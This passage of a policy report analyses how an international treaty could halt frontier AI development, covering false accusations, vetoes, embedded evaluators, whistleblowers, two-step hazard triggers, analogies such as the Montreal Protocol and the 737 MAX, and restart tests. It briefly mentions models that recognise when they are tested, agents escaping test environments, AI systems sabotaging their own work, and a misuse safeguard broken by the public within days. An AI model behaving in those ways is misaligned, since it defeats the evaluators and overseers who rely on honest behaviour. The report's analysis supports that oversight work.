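The calculation leaves out some important factors. A developer that hides its result keeps earning money and extending its lead, which makes concealment more attractive, but its staff may be frightened of what they have built and want help. The calculation also assumes that the developer has tested its AI model properly, and fear of a sanction may discourage such testing.

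### False alarms

If reports are easy to make, so are false ones. In the toy model, a leader that halts alone loses 20 because its rivals catch up, so a rival might gain up to that much from a false accusation. With a one in ten chance of success, the accusation would be worth up to 2 on average and take almost no effort to make. A fine of a little over 2.2 for a failed accusation would remove the incentive to make it, but would also discourage an honest engineer whose evidence was strong but incomplete.

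A halt for everyone removes much of this temptation, because the accuser has to stop too. But a company that is far behind loses little by stopping, and may be happy to see the leader held back. The leader could also abuse the rule by exaggerating the danger of its own model to protect its lead.

An agency can reduce the problem by checking an accusation before acting on it. In early 2003 the United States gave the IAEA documents that appeared to show Iraq trying to buy uranium from Niger. The IAEA found they were forgeries and told the Security Council in March, about a month after receiving them. An AI agency could similarly let an accusation alone trigger an inspection but not a halt. Its inspectors would need to get into the accused company quickly, since a month is a long time to wait if the accusation is true.

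### Governments that judge themselves

The leading AI developers are in the United States and China, and both countries can veto Security Council decisions. The UN Charter requires a state that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on ways to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force. Either country could therefore veto a penalty against itself.

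In March 2024, Russia similarly used its veto to end the work of a panel of experts that monitored UN sanctions on North Korea, while the panel was investigating North Korean arms transfers to Russia. Russia argued that the sanctions regime was out of date and needed a time limit.

The United States and China would also sit on any board modelled on the IAEA's, which reserves seats for the states most advanced in nuclear technology. Including them makes sense because they have the expertise and a halt they opposed would not stop much. No state has a veto on the IAEA's board, so other governments could in principle outvote the United States or China on a similar board. Governments on the IAEA's board have outvoted China and Russia, but in a case about Iran rather than about either of them.

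A hazard declaration doesn't need a vote if one official makes it, as the Director-General does at the WHO. But governments elect the Director-General and fund the WHO. If the head of a similar AI agency declared an American model dangerous, the agency might lose its US funding.

An AI treaty could get around a veto by letting a halt continue unless the board voted to end it. The snapback procedure for Iran used a similar default, under which sanctions returned after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. But anyone able to trigger a halt could then stop a rival's work for at least a month, so negotiators would need strong protection against false alarms.

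A determined government can also disable the body that judges it. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings in trade disputes unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them. The United States could not veto the rulings it disliked, so it blocked new appointments to the appeals body. By December 2019 the appeals body had too few members to hear new cases. No voting rule can fully protect an AI agency from this, so the United States and China would each have to value a working agency more than winning every case.

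### Evaluators inside the companies

Governments that distrust one another's judgement might still accept facts from a neutral source. The closest example in 2026 is the *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with employee-like access inside an AI company. In September Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators. A month later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the companies they assess.

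Anthropic gave a team of six METR employees equipment, office space and much the same access as its own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The company compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks.

METR's first big assessment under high access concerned AI that speeds up AI research, the ability that worries many supporters of a halt. From August 12 to October 29, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff studied Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

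METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The main measurement, from Anthropic's index of general ability, showed progress at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models reduced the figure to 1.4.

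An official deciding on a halt would struggle to use this result. If a treaty set its threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress, reasonable analysts could disagree about whether a company had crossed it. METR had excellent access by current standards, so more access alone would not resolve the disagreement.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic about an existing threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR can only publish its disagreement, whereas an IAEA inspector's disagreement with a state goes to a board that can act on it.

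### Who may read the evidence?

Even METR's freedom to publish has limits. Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings, EconoTimes reports, but it can require redactions within preset categories and decides what falls into them. Its redaction rights for the November assessment seem broader. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, though METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

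This explanation is reasonable, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could undermine safety. But people other than Anthropic's rivals also want to see the evidence. On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic about the redactions and requested the full report. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on December 4, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), in a reply with the same title, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He argued that commercial secrecy justifies withholding material from the public but not from a parliamentary committee.

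Byrne's request is close to how the IAEA works. Its inspectors must protect commercial secrets, but the state under inspection does not edit their reports, and the governments on the board can read them. An AI agency could work the same way if governments trusted it to prevent leaks. That would be harder than in the nuclear case, because some of the governments reading the reports would have their own AI companies.

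OpenAI's arrangements are similar to Anthropic's. In November, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if the finding were meant to trigger a halt.

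### How independent are the evaluators?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, strongly criticizes the comparison with banks. He points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose severe fines. He also doubts that evaluators can remain independent while sitting beside company employees who earn several times as much, since many evaluators will eventually want jobs there. He expects them to end up more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

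In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Financial auditors with such ties might have to withdraw.

Gyges is right that METR lacks authority. The charge that it is too close to Anthropic is harder to assess. Two months after Gyges and Karpf wrote, METR published its doubts about Anthropic's threshold and made clear how much evidence the company had removed. A captured evaluator would probably have avoided doing so. But one critical report doesn't show how METR would behave if its findings could stop Anthropic's work.

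Government evaluators would have more authority, but they might not be more independent of the industry. The Commons science committee's letter also concerned Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, who had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while intending to remain chair of a public agency that funds AI research. The committee's chair called this a clear conflict of interest. A government evaluator without legal powers also still depends on the company's consent, so a company that can choose among evaluators can avoid the one it likes least. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute.

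The White House accord of September 2026 leaves that choice in place. Mascellino describes the four layers of control it calls for at each company. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls. Everyone, including the outside auditor, reports to a committee of the company's board, which makes sure that the problems are fixed.

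Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves, though the accord mentions possible future laws. Its signatories already disagree with the White House about how much it achieved. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Anthropic has promised to propose by December 15 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and guarantee their access. The proposal might answer some of Karpf's objections.

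Even with better legal powers, evaluators would face technical problems. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators use inconsistent methods, which makes their results hard to compare. Evaluators who test a model alone may also miss what it can do with supporting software, and good software can let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Some models also show signs of recognising when they are being tested.

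These problems are worse between rival states. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine how one country could test another's model. The inspectors would need to be sure they were testing the real model and not a weaker substitute, and the developer's country would need to be sure the inspectors could not steal it. Secure chips could help with both problems by running only code that both sides had approved, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-funded intelligence service.

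### Employees as a check

Scher and Thiergart have more confidence in people, and expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well for checking a wide range of claims, including those about how developers build their models. An engineer may know that a company skipped a test or hid a result long before an inspector could prove it.

A dispute at OpenAI shows how fragile this source of information can be. On October 9, 2026, the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

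Korbak said OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three researchers said they feared that the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A company is entitled to protect its secrets, and a researcher can mishandle confidential information and still raise a legitimate concern. Employees elsewhere cannot tell who is right either, so they may become more cautious about talking to evaluators, whichever account is true.

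A treaty could reduce this risk by giving employees a right to speak to inspectors without their employer's permission. The inspectors would have to keep what they learned confidential, and someone other than the employer would have to decide whether an employee had disclosed too much.

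## Can a declared hazard create the duty whose breach is then found?

An AI treaty could use a *two-step trigger*, in which a hazard declaration starts a halt and a non-compliance finding enforces it. All parties would promise in advance to stop specified work if an agreed body declared a certain kind of hazard. A government would breach the treaty only by letting the work continue after the declaration, not by creating the hazard. A government that kept inspectors out would face an unable-to-verify finding.

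Suppose the company in the opening example reports that its model can do most AI research. The company has done nothing wrong, so it faces no sanction. The agency declares such models a hazard, and every government has three days to stop training runs above a stated size. If a rival company's run above that size is still going on the fourth day, the rival's government is in breach, however weak the model is.

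This sequence satisfies the rule that a breach needs a prior obligation. The obligation begins on the day the treaty takes effect, although nobody has to act on it until the declaration. An army reservist similarly agrees to serve before anyone knows whether there will be a war.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, argue against using tests of dangerous capabilities as the main trigger for a pause, because such tests miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. They prefer a compute threshold, which an expert panel would revise as training methods improved. A two-step trigger could use both. An agency could consider tests, incidents and whistleblowers' reports when deciding whether to declare a hazard, and then define the work that must stop in terms of compute. Inspectors would then only have to establish whether chips were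 running a forbidden job.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Expert panels assess the science at least every four years, and the parties can then tighten the limits on any chemical already on the treaty's list. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes most of the developed and most of the developing countries voting. The new limit normally binds every party six months after official notice, without ratification, even those that voted against it. In 1990 the parties used this power to turn a planned 50% cut in CFCs, the best known of these chemicals, into a complete phase-out by 2000. In 1992 they brought the deadline for developed countries forward from 2000 to 1996.

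A separate procedure deals with countries that miss the limits. A committee of ten parties examines the case and recommends a response. The full meeting of the parties can then offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the 1996 deadline. They supported aid for Russia but restricted its exports of the chemicals, and Russia stopped making CFCs in 2000.

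An AI treaty could copy the power to tighten a limit without a new ratification. It could also copy the restriction that adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Governments evidently found it easier to delegate decisions about how strict the rules should be than about what they should cover.

The Protocol's pace would not suit AI. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that ozone depletion is slow and roughly linear, while AI development is fast and exponential. Six months' notice would let many developers finish the training run that the halt was meant to stop. The Protocol also allowed years for the transition, which Gomes (2026) cites in *The Open-Weight Paradox* as a reason to tolerate older AI chips without built-in controls while holding new ones to a stricter standard. This is sensible for replacing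 hardware, but a halt that took years to begin would be useless. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs, whereas AI companies have no obvious substitute for a more capable model.

### The UN Security Council

Under Article 39 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can act once it determines that there is a "threat to the peace", even if nobody has broken the law. The Charter does not define the term. In September 2014 the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa such a threat, but it only urged states to help. It had gone further in 2004, when it declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat and ordered every state to adopt laws to keep these weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. UN members promise in the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, so the order bound even states that had joined no treaty on these weapons.

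Article 40 is closer still to a two-step trigger. The Council can order provisional measures without prejudging anyone's rights, and it must then take account of any failure to comply. In July 2006 it used this article to order Iran to suspend uranium enrichment, and it asked the IAEA to report by August 31 on whether Iran had complied. Iran did not stop, so an activity that its safeguards agreement allowed became a violation within weeks. However, the case had begun with a finding of non-compliance, so the order already implied some blame on Iran's part.

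Without a new treaty, the Council could in principle declare an AI capability a threat to the peace and order every state to halt work on it, but the United States or China could veto the order. The Council also has no agreed criteria for an AI threat and no inspectors who could check data centres. A treaty would have to supply both, along with a different way of making decisions.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

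Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on March 11, the European Union on March 12, and the United States on March 13. Investigators had not yet established the cause, but the two flights had behaved in similar ways. US law lets the Federal Aviation Administration ground a type of aircraft because it is unsafe, without deciding who is at fault. An airline that flies it anyway breaks the law, whether or not it agrees about the danger. Aviation regulators therefore already use a two-step trigger within their own countries, in which declaring a hazard creates a duty and an airline can then be found to have breached it.

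Settling who was at fault took much longer. Investigators found that one faulty sensor could cause flight-control software to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA over this software. The FAA had already lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months, on condition that airlines installed new software, made other repairs and retrained their pilots.

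An AI agency could adopt several features of this case. The regulators stopped every aircraft of the type instead of looking for a guilty airline, and they acted before they could fully explain the danger. They set conditions for flying again that were specific to what had gone wrong. The hazard was clearly tied to one company, a large American exporter, and this delayed the American regulator by a couple of days but did not stop it from acting.

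However, regulators did not ground the aircraft until it had crashed twice. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the aircraft might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. The FAA let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

Two other differences make AI harder. Each country could protect its own airspace by closing it to the MAX, so no treaty was necessary, but a country cannot protect itself from a dangerous AI model by banning it at home. Grounding the MAX also left Boeing's rival Airbus free to sell aircraft, which was reasonable because Airbus's aircraft did not share the fault. But the leading AI models are probably much more alike in the abilities that would worry an agency.

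### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a two-step trigger that a panel of independent scientists can set off. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel may send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The panel must give its reasons but does not have to allege a breach.

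The Commission can then demand documents and evaluate the model. If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request measures to reduce that risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 93*. It can also ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The AI Office may first hold talks with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company makes in those talks legally binding.

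The law calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one can be fined. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and allows it only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. A company that has complied with every other rule in the Act can therefore commit its first violation by keeping its model on sale after learning that the model is a hazard.

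These powers have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), so they were in force in early December. The Commission does not appear to have ordered any model off the market yet. The Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. It lets national authorities demand corrections to a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people, as the European Commission's *Article 82* describes. That rule will matter little for now, because the EU has postponed its requirements for some high-risk systems until December 2027 and for those built into regulated products until August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

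The Act shows that legislators will accept a duty that starts with a suspected danger. But it would be a weak way to halt AI development. The powers to restrict, withdraw and recall models apply to the European market, so a company could take a model off sale in Europe and keep training its successor in California. The Commission also acts against one provider at a time, which leaves rivals free to continue. And a company might choose to pay the fine. If its annual turnover were €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, which could be less than it would lose by falling behind.

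The Commission also depends on learning of a danger in time. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026). The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the new powers took effect, Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

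### The pause power in the draft treaty

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives one agency powers over both declaring a hazard and finding a breach. Under Article IV, the agency can pause a supervised training run, or a whole class of them, over "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors" without finding that anyone broke a rule.

The agency also helps find violations. It normally keeps what it learns about a declared run confidential, but if it determines that the run violates the treaty, it must give every party enough information to judge whether it does. After pausing a class of runs, the agency could therefore accuse a government of letting one continue, and the other governments could check the accusation themselves.

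Giving both tasks to one agency is efficient, because the staff who monitor a run will be the first to notice either a danger or a breach. It also creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that has paused a company's work at great expense has a reason to find that the company was doing something wrong. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that it was not written by experts in international law and that states would probably divide its mechanisms among several treaties.

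The later version by Scher and colleagues separates the tasks more clearly. A technical body orders the pause, and an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, decides whether anyone has violated the agreement. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The drafters shortened the five-day deadline from the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, and *Article XI*, their commentary on the original draft, suggests that even five days may be too long. If the council confirms a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend forceful action. But the council needs consensus, so either country could block a finding against itself.

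Neither version specifies when a pause must end. In the original, a pause lasts until the agency considers the run safe, with no test for deciding this, and the later version uses almost the same words. It is odd that a pause could last indefinitely unless either country vetoed it, when an emergency cut in the compute limits lapses after 30 days without the council's approval. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a short guide to the later agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions a general review every three years, which is far too slow to correct a mistaken pause.

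### An illustrative timeline

The following timeline, invented for this report, shows how a two-step trigger with an expiry date could work. The lengths of time are guesses.

| Day | What happens | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A company finds that its model can do most AI research, and reports it within 24 hours | The company |
| 1–4 | Experts examine the evidence and ask other developers what their models can do | An expert panel |
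| 5 | The agency declares a provisional hazard, which obliges all parties to stop training runs above a stated size for 30 days | The agency's head |
| 8 | The deadline for stopping passes, and governments declare what their large data centres are doing | Governments |
| 8–20 | Inspectors check the declarations | Inspectors |
| 20 | One government still refuses access to a site with 10,000 chips, and gets five days to explain | The agency |
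| 25 | The board finds that it cannot verify the halt at that site | The board |
| 35 | The halt lapses unless the board has confirmed it for another 90 days and published tests for restarting | The board |
| 125 | The halt lapses again unless the board renews it | The board |

Before day 8, nobody can be in breach of the duty to stop. The finding on day 25 is that the government promised to let inspectors confirm the halt and they were unable to. It is not a finding that the government ran a forbidden job, since the site might be a military one where the only things hidden are military secrets.

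The consequence of refusing access should match what the inspectors know. The board could require the site to shut down and stay shut, even after other developers restart, until inspectors have been inside. The government would then lose something by refusing access, even if nobody ever proved what the chips had been doing.

If the site's chips were Nvidia H100s running at half their peak speed, they could still perform about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations between day 8 and day 25, nearly 15 times the size at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. Their agreement would be faster in one respect, because a government would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the Executive Council's call for an inspection.

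Chips could also enforce part of the halt. Gomes proposes requiring AI hardware to confirm its compliance at regular intervals. A missed check-in would restrict the hardware but not shut it down at once. The site's capacity would then start to fall without a vote, while an innocent fault would do limited harm. Most existing chips lack such secure controls, so inspectors would have to check compliance for some years.

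### Will states promise in advance?

A government that accepts a two-step trigger gives other people the power to stop one of its most valuable industries. Finke expects governments to want a way out of any agreement on AI, because their view of the risks and benefits may change faster than in other fields. Without an acceptable way to leave, they are more likely to cheat.

The treaty could narrow what states promise by listing both the hazards that count and the work that a declaration can stop. Under the Montreal Protocol, states accepted binding decisions about chemicals on an agreed list but kept control over additions to it. An AI treaty might list automated AI research, help with biological weapons and loss of control over a model as hazards, and let a declaration halt only training runs above a certain size. Companies could keep selling their existing models, which would protect most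 of their income during a short halt.

A narrow list would reduce the freedom to respond to unforeseen dangers. A treaty could restore some of that freedom by letting the agency's head order a halt over an unlisted danger for a shorter time, perhaps two weeks, and requiring a larger majority to extend it.

A right to withdraw would also reassure governments, but they could use it to escape a halt. Finke recommends four months' notice, based on the fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre. A signatory that saw an outsider starting to build one could then leave in time to stay ahead. Scher and colleagues want 12 months, during which the withdrawing state must cooperate with steps to ensure that it cannot later build superintelligence. In the timeline above, the provisional halt and its first extension last 120 days, so a government that gave four months' notice on the day of the declaration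 would stay bound for about the whole period.

For longer halts, the treaty could delay any withdrawal until the halt ended. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons has a comparable rule, under which a state at war when its withdrawal notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. The United States and China would probably accept such a rule only if every halt had a maximum length, since without one they would be making the open-ended promise they wanted to avoid.

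### The cost of false alarms

An agency that acts on early evidence will sometimes be wrong. A short provisional halt reduces the harm from its mistakes. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each month of a halt does 1 unit of harm, and one declaration in five is correct. If every declaration leads to a year-long halt, each halt does 12 units of harm, and there are five halts for every real danger. The halts are worthwhile only if stopping a real danger prevents more than 5 × 12 = 60 units of harm.

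Now suppose the agency halts work for one month, finds out whether the danger is real, and extends the halt to a year only if it is. The average cost falls to 1 + (0.2 × 11) = 3.2, and the harm prevented has to exceed only 5 × 3.2 = 16. Many people who worry about advanced AI would put the harm far above either figure, but a government that doubted them might still accept the second arrangement.

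The calculation assumes that a month is long enough to recognise a false alarm. This is plausible if someone made a mistake in a test or misread the results. It is much less plausible if experts agree on what the model can do but not on how dangerous that is. They might still disagree on day 35 as they did on day 5, and the treaty would need a rule for that. Requiring proof of danger to extend a halt would end many halts too early, while requiring proof of safety to lift one might prevent any halt from ending. As a compromise, the treaty could allow a single extension on reasonable suspicion and require stronger evidence for the next.

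The calculation also leaves out the damage repeated false alarms would do to the agency's credibility. The agency should therefore say openly when it was wrong and end the halt that day instead of waiting for it to expire.

### Pressure on whoever declares

Companies and governments would try hard to influence a decision that could stop the AI industry for a month. The FAA's handling of the 737 MAX is a warning. The FAA knew the aircraft best, but the day after the second crash it was still telling airlines that the aircraft was safe to fly. It grounded the aircraft only after the other two big regulators, China's and Europe's, had done so.

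An AI treaty could likewise let more than one body act. If the agency's head refused to declare a hazard, a large majority of the expert panel could impose the 30-day halt. Lobbyists who wanted to prevent a halt would then have to win over both the head and the panel, but lobbyists who wanted one, perhaps for a company that was falling behind, would need to win over only one of them. Publishing the panel's reasons and the members' financial interests would help against both kinds of pressure.

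Keeping the panel and the agency's head out of the second step would also help. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish setting rules, enforcing them and verifying compliance, as a tax system separates the tax code from collection and audits. In the timeline above, experts judge the danger, inspectors report whether the work has stopped, and a board decides what to do about anyone who continues. A company that persuaded the experts that its model was harmless would still have to obey the halt until the agency ended it.

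Finke expects a fixed end date for a halt to become a focus for efforts to influence whether governments renew it. If renewal needed the consent of both the United States and China, a company could end the halt by persuading either government not to renew it. A majority vote would be harder to manipulate, but the two governments might refuse to join on those terms.

### How a halt ends

A WHO emergency ends when the outbreak no longer meets the criteria, but this rule would not work for a dangerous AI capability. Once a company knows how to build a model that can do most AI research, that knowledge does not fade as an epidemic does. A halt that lasted until the danger had gone might never end, so the conditions for restarting should depend mainly on the safeguards around the capability. OpenAI used such conditions when it restarted its largest training run in August 2026.

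Treaties offer little guidance on such conditions. Finke examined eight agreements or groups of agreements on weapons and the environment and found none that specified what would have to be achieved for the whole treaty to end. Their terms mostly cover how long the treaty lasts and how a dissatisfied state can leave. He distinguishes *termination conditions*, which end an agreement, from *relaxation conditions*, which only loosen its limits. Relaxation suits a halt to AI development better, because an agency could raise the permitted size of training runs in stages and stop again if something went wrong.

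Finke's comparison of possible conditions shows why the choice is difficult:

- A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but it says nothing about whether AI has become safer. Developers who expect the limit to end may also spend the time preparing to race ahead.
- A period without AI incidents is only weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe, and somebody who wanted to prolong the halt could cause an incident on purpose.
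- Progress in safety research and in society's ability to cope with AI would reflect the risk most accurately, but experts do not agree on how to measure it.

He recommends a compromise for a long-term limit on AI. The limit would last five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. If governments had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. He takes the idea from the ozone regime, which began in 1985 with a promise to cooperate on research and set binding limits only two years later. Unlike that regime, his proposal would apply limits from the start.

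A two-step trigger could follow the same pattern in weeks instead of years. The agency would declare the hazard first, and the board would have to publish the restart tests before the provisional halt ran out. If the board could not agree on any tests by day 35, the halt would lapse. Governments that wanted the halt to continue would have a strong reason to propose tests that a careful developer could pass, and those that opposed it would have a reason to stall. The treaty could limit stalling by including basic tests that applied automatically if the board agreed on nothing better.

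The tests should fit the declared hazard, as the FAA's conditions fitted the fault in the 737 MAX. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, a developer might have to show that its monitors were running and that outside testers could not get an agent out of the test environment. For automated AI research, it might have to show that people could still detect an AI system that sabotaged its own work. Developers could restart one at a time as they passed, which would reward those that had invested in safety. The first to pass would also gain a lead, so its rivals would examine the result closely.

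A safeguard can pass a test and still fail in use. Finke describes a safeguard against misuse that testers attacked for a total of 3,000 hours. No tester got the model to produce harmful output in all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A restart test should therefore be open to many independent attackers. If a safeguard fails after the restart, the agency should be able to stop the work again without a new declaration.
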